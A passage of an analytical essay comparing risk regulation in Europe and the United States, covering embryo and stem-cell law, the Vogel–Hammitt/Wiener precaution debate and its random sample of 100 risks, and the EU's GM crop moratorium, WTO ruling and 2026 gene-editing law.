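American courts have become less friendly to IVF as well. Jasanoff noted in 2005 that abortion rulings such as *Roe v. Wade* protected a woman's liberty without settling what an embryo is. The Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in 2022. In February 2024 Alabama's Supreme Court held that frozen embryos counted as children under the state's wrongful-death law, and several clinics stopped IVF treatment. Within weeks the state legislature passed a law shielding them from such suits. As in Jasanoff's account, people acted first, and courts and legislatures sorted out the result. But the Alabama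 ruling was closer to German doctrine than to anything she attributes to the United States.

### Britain and Germany since 2005

The 14-day limit is still British law, but scientists can now keep embryos alive that long. In 2024 the regulator, the HFEA, recommended that Parliament extend the limit to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.

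On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, recommended a maximum of 30 days. Scientists would have to justify a time limit for each project that ran past day 14, and the HFEA would enforce that limit as a condition of the licence. The extra time would let them watch the first organs form and see the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. The council hopes this will reduce miscarriages and make IVF more successful. It consulted the public first, much as the government did over GM crops in 2003, and held a citizens' summit of 110 people.

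Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. She pointed out that the limit restricted scientists very little in 1990, when nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than a few days, and that scientists began to call for an extension when the limit seemed likely to get in their way. She added that the public hears about the benefits from the people who stand to gain most from the research, and that earlier promises about stem cells now look exaggerated.

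Her history is hard to dispute, and it weakens the case for treating the 14-day rule as a model of successful restriction, because for most of the time the rule has existed, scientists could not keep embryos alive in the lab that long anyway. Parliament's response to the 30-day proposal will be a better test of British attitudes.

Germany has loosened its rules twice. It changed the cut-off date in 2008, then made a larger change concerning genetic tests on IVF embryos, which doctors and lawyers had generally taken to be illegal. In 2010 the Federal Court of Justice acquitted a Berlin doctor who had carried out such tests and reported himself to the authorities. The Bundestag responded in 2011 with a law that keeps a general ban but exempts couples at high risk of passing on a serious hereditary disease, or of a miscarriage or stillbirth. An ethics commission must approve each case.

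*Once Set in Stone* (2026), a working paper based on the parliamentary record, reports that the same arguments and cross-party alliances appeared in the 2002 and 2011 debates. It concludes that the earlier decision narrowed the choices open to later politicians. The wording of the two laws supports this, since both ban a practice in principle and then allow supervised exceptions. However, the paper covers only two debates, which may have been similar because the same legislators held the same beliefs both times.

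The Stem Cell Act is less restrictive in practice than its wording suggests. According to the German government, the authorities had issued 191 permits by the end of 2023, and about 100 research groups at 52 institutions held at least one. Officials found every application they decided in 2022 and 2023 ethically acceptable. Bayer, for example, has a permit to improve how it grows and freezes the cells for a Parkinson's treatment already in clinical trials. The Max Planck Institute for Molecular Genetics in Berlin may use stem cells to build blastoids, which resemble embryos about a week old, and test whether they can pause their development. A few years ago, scientists could have studied such questions only in real embryos, which German law forbids them to use.

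Blastoids also raise the old problem of classification. McKay (2026) reports in *The Embryo Nobody Conceived, and the Law That Never Saw It Coming* that no American law determines when a blastoid becomes an embryo.

Even so, the cut-off date obstructs German research, as the government acknowledges. In its 2025 report, the government repeated an earlier complaint that the date might prevent the development of treatments that doctors elsewhere are already testing with success. In May 2026, Germany's main research organisations lobbied parliament and the research ministry for reform, complaining that scientists may use only imported and often outdated stem-cell lines (Allianz der Wissenschaftsorganisationen, *Modernisierung der Regelungen für embryonale Stammzellforschung*, 2026).

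The rule has lasted 24 years, even though scientists have advised against it and the government itself has complained about it. Veto points could explain this, and so could electoral caution, because few politicians gain by reopening a debate about the status of the embryo.

### What crossed borders

The clearest case of displacement is that of a patient, Diane Blood. While her husband Stephen was dying of bacterial meningitis, doctors took sperm from him at her request and without his consent. British law barred her from using it, and the authorities refused permission. She won on appeal in February 1997 because European law gave her the right to take the sperm to a country such as Belgium, whose rules allowed the treatment. She had two children after treatment in Brussels. British law remained just as strict, but people who could take sperm to Belgium could now avoid it.

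Scientists can't move as easily, because they need laboratories, colleagues and salaries. The German government knows of several foreign researchers who turned down posts in Germany, mainly because of its limits on embryo and stem-cell work, but it gives no total. The refusals are clearer evidence of a loss to Germany than of a gain to another country.

German law can also restrict work abroad. Scientists at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg developed a microscope technique that drew great interest abroad, but they may not help foreign colleagues apply it to human embryos, even where the work is legal. During EuroStemCell, a European research project, German scientists avoided partner laboratories that used newer stem-cell lines because they feared prosecution when they got home, according to CORDIS, the EU's research news service. The 2008 reform limited the Stem Cell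 Act to cells inside Germany, but the Embryo Protection Act still deters cooperation on embryos. When a law applies to researchers abroad, some of the work they would have done does not happen at all.

Britain's limit spread to other countries. Many of them adopted the 14-day rule, which cost them little while no laboratory could reach it.

*Growing Stem Cells* (2012), by Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern, compared the number of American papers on human embryonic stem cells with the number expected without Bush's policy. American output fell 35 to 40% short, mostly between 2001 and 2003, and then largely recovered. Researchers at elite universities and those with foreign partners led the recovery. The limits therefore slowed American research for a few years and shifted it towards scientists with other funding or foreign colleagues. These findings are not evidence that scientists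 emigrated.

California tried to replace the missing federal money. In November 2004 its voters approved Proposition 71, which authorised $3 billion in bonds for stem-cell research and gave priority to work that the federal government would not fund. Lawsuits kept the state from selling the bonds until 2007, so its money can explain little of a recovery that began around 2004. In 2020, eleven years after Obama lifted the federal funding limits, Californians approved another $5.5 billion for the programme.

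## A random sample of 100 risks in Europe and the United States

Crops and embryos are only two of the thousands of risks that governments regulate. David Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) argues that the United States was generally stricter than Europe from about 1960 to 1990, and that Europe has been stricter since. On this account, the common view of Europe as the more cautious of the two is true only of recent decades.

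### Vogel's reversal

Many of the early American examples appear in Vogel's (2003) essay *The Politics of Risk Regulation in Europe and the United States*. American and British officials read the same studies of the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin. The Americans concluded that the chemicals caused cancer and banned most uses, while the British saw no cancer risk and imposed no restrictions. A 1983 comparison of approvals for liquefied gas terminals found that California's criteria would have ruled out the site Britain had approved in Scotland, and Britain's criteria would have allowed a terminal in Los Angeles harbour.

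American caution also had drawbacks. In 1962, after the scandal over thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects, Congress made drug approval slower and more expensive. Over the 1960s, companies introduced nearly four times as many new medicines in Britain as in the United States.

Vogel's later examples run the other way. In The Regulatory Review's *The Politics of Precaution*, a short summary of his book, he lists Europe's bans on growth hormones in beef and antibiotics in animal feed, its limits on GM crops, and its broad law on chemical safety, REACH. He gives three causes for the change:

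- **Public opinion.** After 1990, alarms about unacceptable risks rang more often and more loudly in Europe, while surveys suggest that Americans became more satisfied with the rules they had.
- **Leaders' preferences.** Until 1990 both American parties often supported stricter rules, but congressional Republicans have strongly opposed them since the mid-1990s. In Europe, many politicians on the centre-right went on supporting them, and EU leaders tied the growth of the single market to rising standards.
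- **Criteria for judging risk.** American procedures and court rulings increasingly demanded formal risk assessment, which guards against restricting something harmless. Europeans had been through several failures of lax regulation and adopted the precautionary principle, which guards against permitting something harmful.

Electoral politics and shocks do most of the work in this account.

### How the sample worked

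Vogel chose his cases from thousands of possible ones. A scholar who picked tobacco, fine-particle pollution and unpasteurised cheese could make the United States look more cautious than Europe today. American rules are stricter on all three, according to *Transatlantic Patterns of Risk Regulation* (2017), a report that the International Risk Governance Council first wrote for the European Parliament.

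Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tried to avoid hand-picking the risks they compared. They collected 403 lists of risks from 252 publications, most of them academic studies of what people fear. After dropping entries about other regions and merging duplicates, they had 2,878 distinct risks, from which they drew 100 at random. The sample included smoking, oil refineries, nuclear weapons tests, roller coasters, snowboarding, sake and working as a rodeo performer.

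For each risk, the researchers compared European and American rules for every year from 1970 to 2004. A year scored +1 if Europe's rules were stricter, −1 if America's were, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers could not tell. The score also reflects which side acted first, because an early lead counts every year until the other side catches up. If the United States regulated a risk throughout the period and Europe adopted an equally strict rule in 1990, the risk would score −1 for 20 years and 0 for 15, an average of −0.57.

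Two of the researchers scored all 100 risks separately, then settled their differences by discussion. They rated their confidence in each score from 0 to 3 and weighted the scores by these ratings, so that less certain scores counted for less. A European lead with a confidence of 2 out of 3 would count as +0.67.

### What Hammitt and colleagues found

Over all risks and years, the average was +0.04 with the confidence weights and −0.02 without them, and neither differs significantly from zero. The balance changed little until about 1990, then moved slightly towards Europe, whose average lead was still below 0.1 in 2004.

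The weighted score rose by 0.06 between the first five years and the last five, the same change as if three risks in a hundred had gone from stricter in America to stricter in Europe and the other 97 had not changed. The unweighted score rose by 0.12, equivalent to six risks in a hundred. Hammitt and colleagues call the evidence for a trend after 1989 no more than suggestive.

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
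|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| From equal to stricter in Europe | 9 |
| From stricter in the United States to equal | 7 |
| From stricter in the United States to stricter in Europe | 5 |
| From equal to stricter in the United States | 11 |
| From stricter in Europe to equal | 2 |
| From stricter in Europe to stricter in the United States | 1 |
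| Back and forth, or some other pattern | 12 |

Only five of the 100 risks made the full reversal that Vogel describes, but he claimed a literal reversal only in some cases. His broader claim was that European rules had become more likely to be the stricter ones. In the sample, 21 risks moved towards Europe being stricter and 14 towards the United States being stricter. This is the direction he predicted, but if moves either way were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in ten.

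The timing also raises doubt about one of the causes he proposes, because American rules became relatively stricter during the 1980s, mostly under Ronald Reagan, who is not usually seen as favoring regulation.

### Where the United States was more cautious

Wiener, Hammitt, Michael Rogers and Peter Sand updated the study in a book, *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), which also included a dozen case studies. They agreed with Vogel that Europe had been stricter since 1990 about GM food, beef hormones, toxic chemicals and climate change, but found the United States stricter about fine particles, tobacco, terrorism and mad cow disease.

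Mad cow disease is the most surprising of these, given how much it damaged Europeans' confidence in their regulators. The United States banned beef from affected countries earlier than the EU did and kept the ban much longer. It also turned away blood donors who had spent more than three months in Britain between 1980 and 1996, although no study had yet shown that people could catch the disease from blood. The Food and Drug Administration called this a precautionary measure. Europe was stricter about testing cattle, which it did at slaughter, while the United States tested those that looked ill.

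The blood rule excluded a small minority of American donors, but in Britain it would have excluded nearly every adult. Two governments equally worried about the disease could therefore have reached opposite decisions.

Strict rules also do not always succeed. Aldy and Viscusi (2013) argue in *Risk Regulation Lessons from Mad Cows* that American policy cannot be called a success just because the United States had no comparable crisis.

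In some comparisons, neither side is clearly stricter. American processors are allowed to wash chicken in chlorine to kill salmonella, while the EU restricts the washing and requires checks for salmonella at the source. Each side is guarding against a different danger. Similarly, the United States has stricter limits on the car exhaust pollutants that damage lungs, while Europe has stricter limits on carbon dioxide.

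Fabry and Garbasso (2014), who summarised the book for the Jacques Delors Institute, also report that the United States was more cautious than Europe about embryonic stem-cell research. The comparison holds for Britain but not for Germany, where the law was stricter than the American rules.

### The dispute of 2013

In 2013 the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* published five reviews of the two books, with replies. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) compared Vogel to the blind men in the parable, who each touch one part of an elephant and mistake it for the whole animal.

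Vogel answered that the two books disagreed mainly because they covered different cases. As Wiener and colleagues report it, his *Response to Jonathan B. Wiener and R. Daniel Kelemen* (2013) limited the thesis to important risks to consumers and the environment that businesses cause. He measured importance by cost, political prominence or the size of the harm. He left out the blood rule because business had not caused that risk. In *A more Sophisticated Understanding of the Politics of Precaution* (2013), he also suggested that a sample weighted by importance would show a larger shift towards Europe.

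His critics tested whether counting only risks caused by business would change the result. They judged that firms caused at least 80 of the 100 risks, directly or indirectly. All five full reversals were among those 80, so the share of full reversals rose only from 5% to 6%. They also considered the limit arbitrary, since farms, feed makers and blood banks are businesses too.

The argument about importance is harder to dismiss, because weighting the risks differently can reverse the direction of the average change. A risk scores 1 if it moved one step towards Europe, such as from an American lead to equality, and 2 if the lead fully reversed in Europe's favour. Moves towards the United States score −1 or −2 in the same way. The 21 risks that moved towards Europe add 26 points and the 14 that moved the other way subtract 15, for an average of 11/100, or 0.11. If each of the 21 mattered three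 times as much as any other risk, the average would be 63/142, or 0.44. If each of the 14 mattered three times as much instead, it would be −19/128, or −0.15.

The choice of weights can therefore produce a large shift in either direction. Wiener and colleagues call it highly implausible that weighting could make the sample support Vogel's argument, but they compare the 5 or 6% of risks in the net shift with all the rest. Most of the rest either didn't change or moved both ways, and risks that didn't change can make the average shift smaller but can't cancel it.

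Their argument is stronger when they ask which risks kill the most people. Of the risks in the two books, they name tobacco and fine particles, and American rules on both have been stricter than European ones since 1990. Europe has been stricter on climate change, but weighting risks by deaths would probably not support Vogel's argument much.

Weighting by political prominence probably would, but prominence is a poor guide to how often rules differ. Europe's hormone ban became famous because it shut out American beef and led to a case at the World Trade Organization. If both sides had banned the hormones, few people outside farming would have heard of them. Famous cases will therefore include too many disagreements.

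Even so, the random sample does not settle which cases are the better guide to a particular new technology. Frontier AI already divides the public, so it has more in common with GM crops than with roller coasters. Vogel's cases may therefore be the closer comparison, though he did not choose them in a way that allows a reliable estimate of how often Europe ends up stricter.

The reviewers were divided. Adam Burgess accepted that *The Reality of Precaution* had the better evidence but still leaned towards Vogel, because he saw European precaution as largely about identity and symbols. Jane Winn also found Vogel's account closer to her experience of living in Europe. Wiener and colleagues replied that rhetoric is not policy. That is a fair answer about what the rules say, but Burgess may still be right about why Europeans talk about precaution so much. Maria Weimer praised the sampling method,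 and Susan Rose-Ackerman wanted both books to say more about cost-benefit analysis and the values that go into it.

Wiener and colleagues also disputed Vogel's third cause, the change in criteria. American presidents had required agencies to assess the costs and benefits of major rules since the Carter and Reagan administrations, well before 1990, and the EU adopted a similar system from 2001. If such assessments restrain regulators, they should have restrained American ones before the supposed reversal and European ones after it. This is a strong objection to part of Vogel's argument, but it doesn't address the court rulings he also cites. Vogel later added a fourth cause, differences between party systems, in response to critics.

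### The limits of the scores

The method favours a finding of equality in several ways. A lack of information counted as a tie, and for 12 of the 33 "equal" risks the researchers found no rules on either side. Some risks that were too broad to compare also counted as ties, as did many pairs of rules that worked in different ways. For example, the American standard for ozone in the air allowed one day a year above the limit and the European standard allowed 26, but the European limit was lower.

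Other features exaggerate differences, such as overlap between entries in the sample. Fabry and Garbasso's list contains four entries on genetic engineering, all with the same score in Europe's favour, and three on amusement parks and their rides, all with the same score in America's. Subjects that scholars divided finely therefore counted several times, and the sample holds less independent information than 100 distinct risks would. Hammitt and colleagues acknowledge that their tests, which assume independent scores, overstate statistical significance.

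The trend may also be exaggerated because the researchers worked in the United States, where old American regulations were easier to find than old European ones. Missing European rules from the 1970s would make Europe look laxer in that decade than it was, and so overstate its later move towards caution. When European rules could not be found, one of the two scorers often rated the United States as stricter, while the other scored a tie. Their weighted scores differed by 0.10 on average, more than the rise of 0.06. The gap was fairly steady, though, so both scorers' results still showed the same slight shift towards Europe after 1990.

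The scores also count a slightly stricter label and an outright ban as the same lead, and they measure rules as announced, whether or not anyone enforced them. They generally compare the strictest governments on each side of the Atlantic. A state law counted for the United States if it went further than federal law, and the researchers looked for Europe's most cautious country. Vogel was writing mostly about Washington and Brussels, and he noted that California and other states had copied European rules while Congress was deadlocked, so he and the researchers could both be partly right.

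Finally, the data stop in 2004, before the EU adopted REACH. IRGC nevertheless describes the balance as roughly equal from 1970 "to present", which the sample can't show. IRGC's own comparison of food, cars, chemicals and medicines, which is more recent, found that each side was stricter in some cases, but IRGC acknowledges that it did not choose those cases at random.

### Habits of caution and habits of proof

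Even with these flaws, the sample contradicts the idea that Europeans are cautious and Americans are not. If a general attitude to risk determined the rules, one side should have been stricter about most risks most of the time. But among the risks where one side was stricter throughout, Europe was stricter on 11 and the United States on nine. Vogel, who disputes much else, also rejects fixed national cultures of risk because a fixed culture could not produce a reversal, although his 1986 book described distinct national styles of regulation.

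Wiener and colleagues attribute the pattern to the particular crises, organisations and officials involved in each risk. Their explanation is closer to those based on shocks, producer interests and institutions than to those based on national habits. But they did not measure these causes across the sample, so their explanation remains an interpretation of the case studies.

This evidence is a weaker test of Jasanoff's theory, because she claims that publics differ in the proof they demand and in whom they trust to supply it, and strictness scores measure neither. Two countries can set the same limit on a chemical, one by calculating the expected deaths in open hearings and the other by negotiating among experts and industry behind closed doors. Hammitt and colleagues conclude that there are "no simple or categorical national styles of regulation". Their scores support this for how strict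 the rules are, but not for how officials justify them. Pellizzoni and Ylönen (2008), in *Responsibility in Uncertain Times*, likewise argue that disputes over precaution reflect culturally shaped expectations about how experts produce knowledge and how governments use it.

Jasanoff's own early work had a similar result. In 1985 she, Ronald Brickman and Thomas Ilgen compared how the United States, Britain, France and West Germany controlled chemicals. Vogel reports that they found the four countries had broadly similar records on regulating substances suspected of causing cancer, even though British agencies generally wanted more definite evidence before acting.

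The sample does count against the stronger reading of her table of "monsters", in which America encourages new things and Germany forbids them. But it can't test how Britain and Germany differ, because it treats Europe as one place. A proper test of her theory would take the same random risks and record who gave evidence, what kind of proof officials accepted and who could challenge the decision. In 2013 Brendon Swedlow, who worked on the original study, was building a network of scholars to examine a sample of 30 risks in more depth.

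## Europe's halt to GM approvals and how long its effects lasted

GM crops are the best-known item on Vogel's list of risks that Europe came to regulate more strictly than the United States. For about six years around the turn of the century, the EU approved no new GM crop for planting or import. The halt ended in 2004, yet European farmers still grow only one GM crop, a maize that the EU approved before the halt began.

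### How opposition grew, 1996 to 1999

In 1996 the EU allowed imports of an American soybean engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate, and the first cargoes arrived that autumn. Exporters had mixed the GM beans with ordinary ones, and soybean products go into bread, margarine and chocolate, so shoppers could not easily avoid GM food. The share of GM beans in the cargoes was small at first but rose fast. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) reports that farmers worldwide planted 1.7 million hectares of GM crops in 1996 and 39.9 million in 1999.

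In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult cell. Dolly had nothing to do with crops, but her birth made genetics front-page news across Europe. In *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, the social psychologist George Gaskell (2000) describes how British headlines went from national pride to "Hitler's dream" within a day. Within three days journalists were writing mostly about eugenics and designer babies. Gaskell thinks such stories have a lasting effect on how people see later developments.

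He also compared twelve European newspapers with *The Washington Post*. Coverage of GM food grew faster in Europe between 1993 and 1996, before European opinion soured, but the European articles were no more negative than the American ones. He concluded that the amount of coverage turns people against a technology more than its tone does. The timing is consistent with his conclusion, but he compared the European papers with only one American newspaper, and editors also print more about subjects that already worry their readers.

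In 1996 and 1999, interviewers for Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, asked people whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. The 1999 survey covered 16,082 people. Gaskell counted people as supporters if they answered yes on usefulness, morality and encouragement, whether or not they saw a risk. Opponents saw a risk and answered no to the other three questions. Among people in either group, the share of opponents rose from 39% in 1996 to 53% in 1999.

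The 53% excludes everyone whose answers were mixed or incomplete, who made up more than half the sample in 1999. Among all the people interviewed, support fell from 32% to 21%, while opposition rose only from 20% to 24%. The second round of interviews took place in November and December 1999, after governments had stopped approvals, so the halt may have caused some of the change.

The shift varied greatly between countries. Among people with a settled view, opposition rose from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 53% in Britain, but only from 22% to 25% in the Netherlands. Gaskell suggests that a national campaign, which led to supermarket boycotts, may explain the Greek figure.

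Supermarkets did more than any government to take GM food off the shelves. In 1998 Iceland Foods, a small British chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. Larger chains followed, then food manufacturers across the continent. Gaskell attributes this less to doubts about safety than to fear of losing customers. A chain could replace GM soya with ordinary soya at modest cost, and if it didn't, it risked being the last one selling it.

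The withdrawals then increased the anxiety that had caused them. In Gaskell's focus groups, British shoppers took the supermarkets' decisions as proof that they had been eating something unsafe without being told. According to Mohorčich, pressure in a food chain tends to pass from buyers to sellers, so the retailers' decisions soon affected the processors and grain traders who supplied them.

Some governments also restricted crops that the EU had already approved. The law let a government do this provisionally if it had reason to believe that a crop was dangerous. By December 1999 Austria, Luxembourg and France had done so, according to a Reuters report (Mann, 1999). The EU's scientific committee found no new evidence to justify Austria's ban on two kinds of GM maize, but the European Commission was in no hurry to take any government to court.

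### The declaration of June 1999

On 24 and 25 June 1999, EU environment ministers met to revise the 1990 law on releasing GM organisms. France and Greece asked for a moratorium. BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) reported that the other ministers refused after more than 20 hours of talks. But France and Greece got much the same result by joining Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg in a declaration. The five countries said they would act to have "any new authorisations for growing and placing on the market suspended" until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The Danish parliament's EU information service published the text in *1999 Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (eu.dk, 1999).

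The declaration had no legal force, but the five governments that signed it had enough votes to block approvals. If any government objected to a product, approval needed 62 of the 87 votes that the 15 member states then held, so 26 votes were enough to block it. The five had 30.

A blocked vote did not reject a product, however. Under the 1990 law, the Commission was supposed to approve the product itself if ministers failed to decide within three months. BioWorld reported that the Commission told governments it had a "clear legal obligation" to go on processing applications. In practice, it let the applications wait. A Commission spokesman told The Independent that the declaration described what was already happening, because "there isn't and won't be a sufficient majority for new products". The Commission had also put new applications on hold after research suggested that GM crops might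 harm a species of butterfly.

Seven other governments, including Germany, Spain and Austria, made a separate statement that promised a "thoroughly precautionary approach" and did not mention suspension. They said they would approve nothing until it had been shown to have no adverse effect on health or the environment. This statement reads as milder than the first, but taken literally, its condition is harder to meet, because the EU could pass a labelling law in a few years, while no experiment can show that a crop has no harmful effect at all. Only Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither statement.

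### When the halt began and ended

Accounts give different dates for the halt because nobody formally declared it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 1998 | The Commission approves GM crops for the last time before the halt |
| October 1998 | The halt begins, according to the United States, Canada and Argentina |
| June 1999 | Five governments issue their declaration; the halt begins, according to the World Trade Organization (WTO) |
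| August 2003 | The WTO sets up a panel to judge the case, and the panel finds the halt still in effect |
| May 2004 | The Commission approves a GM sweetcorn, ending the halt |

In its *Executive Summary of the First Submission of the United States* (2004), the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which argues American cases at the WTO, claimed that the EU had approved more than ten GM products up to October 1998 and then suspended its own procedures. The gap between April and October is probably due to the Commission's decisions and the national consents that completed them coming at different times. The panel dated the suspension from June 1999, when there was a public commitment it could cite.

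The panel was set up in August 2003, so that was the last date it had to consider. Some authors wrongly treat it as the end of the halt. In March 2003 the Commission told ministers that 19 applications were waiting, ten of them for planting, as Times Higher Education (2003) reported. Several governments still refused to consider them until the labelling and tracing laws had passed.

At the WTO, the EU denied there had ever been a moratorium. But its environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, had used the word in December 2000, when she said governments would not yet think about lifting it. The campaign site GMWatch has a copy of the news story, titled *EU says GMO "ban" to stay until at least mid-2001*.

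The EU appears to have approved no new GM crop between 1998 and May 2004, and the halt was probably a deliberate policy from June 1999 at the latest.

### The trade ruling of 2006

The United States, Canada and Argentina wanted the WTO to rule that Europe was blocking their exports without scientific grounds. In its reports of 29 September 2006, the panel agreed only in part. The relevant WTO agreement, which covers rules that protect human, animal and plant health, lets governments choose how much protection they want. But they must run approval procedures without "undue delay" and base restrictions on a risk assessment.

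USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* reports that the panel found the general halt broke the rule against undue delay. The panel rejected the other charges against the halt, including the charge that it lacked scientific evidence. It also found unlawful delays for 24 of the 27 individual products in the complaint, and it found that none of the national bans rested on an adequate risk assessment.

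The WTO panel objected to the general halt because it delayed approvals, and to the national bans because of the evidence offered for them. It did not rule that GM crops are safe, or that Europe's approval system was unlawful. Lubieniechi and colleagues combine the two objections when they write that the WTO deemed the moratorium illegal and found no evidence to support the EU's claims of risk.

The ruling changed little. Approvals had resumed two years earlier, and a spokesman for the EU's trade commissioner called the situation "fundamentally different" from the one the panel had judged, according to CORDIS. American industry groups estimated that they had lost about $300 million a year in exports since 1998. National bans also stayed in place after the ruling. In June 2005, while the case was in progress, environment ministers had voted down a Commission proposal to lift them, according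 to the Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Environment Council* (2005).

In January 2008 the United States asked the WTO for permission to retaliate with trade sanctions. The two sides suspended the proceedings a month later and have not resumed them. Canada and Argentina settled their cases, but the American case remains open, and the EU still sends the WTO regular progress reports. According to USTR, American officials complained in April 2026 that the Commission had approved only two products so far that year. The EU's standard reply is that the ruling does not cover its approval system, which its diplomats repeated in EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026).

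### The rules that replaced the halt

The EU adopted the rules that the five governments had said would make them stop blocking approvals. Two laws passed in 2003, which took effect in April 2004, require labels on food made from GM crops, even when refining has removed all the altered DNA, as it does in most cooking oil. Each firm must also tell the next one in the supply chain that a product contains GM material. Accidental traces of up to 0.9% need no label, and neither do meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed. The EU granted its first new approval one month after the rules took effect.

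In March 2015 a new EU directive made national bans on growing GM crops legal. A government may ask a company to leave the country out of its application to grow a GM crop, or may ban the crop after it is approved. It can cite land use, farm policy, economic effects or the wish to keep other crops free of GM material, as long as its reasons do not contradict the EU's own assessment of the environmental risks. The WTO had condemned earlier national bans because governments could not document the danger they claimed, but under the directive they no longer have to claim one. The directive covers only planting, so governments cannot use it to block imports.

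In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants were subject to the EU's 2001 law on GM organisms. The law exempted plants that breeders had altered by older methods with a long safety record, such as exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals. Kenneally and O'Farrell's *Comparison of U.S. GMO Regulation and E.U. GMO Regulation* puts the number of varieties bred this way at more than 3,400. The court decided that the exemption did not extend to newer methods. A breeder who changed one letter of DNA with CRISPR therefore needed full GM approval, while one who used radiation to cause thousands of random mutations needed none.

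That result struck many governments as odd, and in 2019 they asked the Commission for a study. The Commission published it in 2021 and proposed a law in 2023, which was adopted on 17 June 2026. The law divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once a breeder submits evidence of this and officials confirm it, the plant will be exempt from the GM rules. Seed bags will carry a label for farmers, but food will not be labelled. Category 2 plants, which have larger changes, stay under an adapted version of the GM rules. Governments may still forbid farmers to grow category 2 plants, but the European Parliament lists no such right for category 1.

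Organic farmers may use neither kind. The law also leaves out farm animals and microorganisms, which Regnault-Roger and colleagues count among its main gaps.

The law took effect on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, and until then edited plants remain under the old rules, according to the European Commission. Officials still have to write the detailed tests that separate the two categories. They are due to adopt those tests early in 2028, according to the Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*.

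Two lawsuits could still upset this schedule. Slovakia has asked the Court of Justice to strike the law down, and a group led by the German organic breeders Dottenfelder Bio-Saat has sued in the EU's lower court, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Slovakia argues that gene-edited plants must follow the same rules as other GM organisms because the Court of Justice held in 2018 that they are GM organisms. SAFE (2026), a consumer group that supports the case, makes the same argument. It looks weak on its own, because the court was interpreting a 2001 law, which legislators may replace. Slovakia would have a stronger case if it showed that the new law violates the EU treaties, which require environmental policy to follow the precautionary principle.

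### Who changed sides

For each country, the table shows opposition to GM food among people with a settled view, what the government did in 1999, and how it voted when the Council of the EU adopted the gene-editing law in 2026.

| Country | Opposed, 1996 | Opposed, 1999 | Government in June 1999 | Vote in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51% | 81% | Suspend approvals | For |
| Austria | 69% | 70% | Precautionary approach | Against |
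| Luxembourg | 44% | 70% | Suspend approvals | For |
| Denmark | 57% | 65% | Suspend approvals | For |
| France | 46% | 65% | Suspend approvals | For |
| Sweden | 58% | 59% | Precautionary approach | For |
| Italy | 39% | 51% | Suspend approvals | For |
| Germany | 44% | 51% | Precautionary approach | Abstained |
| Spain | 20% | 30% | Precautionary approach | For |
| Netherlands | 22% | 25% | Precautionary approach | For |

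Public opinion explains the 1999 column fairly well, since four of the five governments that stopped approvals had the most hostile publics in the EU apart from Austria's. It explains the 2026 vote much less well, since all five voted for the new law. The votes against came from Austria and five countries that joined the EU after 1999: Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia.

The law passed narrowly. It needed the support of countries with 65% of the EU's population, and on current figures it got about 66%. If Greece alone had abstained, gene-edited plants would have stayed under the GM rules.

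### What remains of the restrictions

GM planting in the EU has never recovered. The only new GM crop the EU has approved for planting since 2000 is a potato from the German company BASF. Approval took 13 years, BASF gave up on the crop after two seasons, and an EU court annulled the approval in 2013. The only GM crop farmers can still plant is a Bt maize approved in 1998, and they grow less of it than they used to. Spain alone planted roughly 100,000 hectares in the late 2010s, while the whole EU planted about 70,000 in 2024. Lubieniechi and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the maize's age, since newer conventional varieties now outperform it. They also report that research on GM crops in the EU fell by 90% between 2010 and 2016, long after the halt had ended.

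Europe's farmers nevertheless buy large amounts of imported soya and maize for feed, most of it GM. The EU's trade deficit in the two crops is more than 10 million tonnes, according to Lubieniechi and colleagues. The Commission still approves new GM crops for import, usually after governments have failed to agree. A GM crop that a French farmer is not allowed to plant can therefore be fed legally to French pigs, and the pork needs no GM label.

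Evidence on attitudes is patchier. In December 2001, 86% of people in the 15 member states agreed that GM food should be introduced only if it was proven safe, and 79% agreed in a later survey of 13 countries that were joining or hoping to join, according to Hellemans in *The Scientist*. The wording encouraged agreement, and many supporters of GM food would have agreed too. In 2010, 66% of Europeans told Eurobarometer that GM organisms in food worried them. In 2019, interviewers for the EU's food safety authority asked people which items on a list concerned them most, and 27% picked GM ingredients, well behind antibiotic and pesticide residues. The questions differed too much to show a fall from 66% to 27%, but the results do suggest that GM food had become one worry among many.

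### Why the restrictions lasted

Veto points affect product approvals and changes to the law differently. When governments deadlock over a single product, the law requires the Commission to approve it, so import approvals have continued. When they deadlock over changing the law, the old law stays in force, which is largely why the GM law of 2001 has survived.

In February 2014, 19 of the EU's 28 governments opposed allowing farmers to grow 1507, an insect-resistant GM maize that had been awaiting approval since 2001. They held 210 of the 352 weighted votes, short of the 260 needed to reject the maize, so the Commission was legally bound to approve it. The Commission never did. Its reasons were political rather than procedural, as it was unwilling to force a crop on 19 governments. A year later, a new law let governments opt out of GM cultivation.

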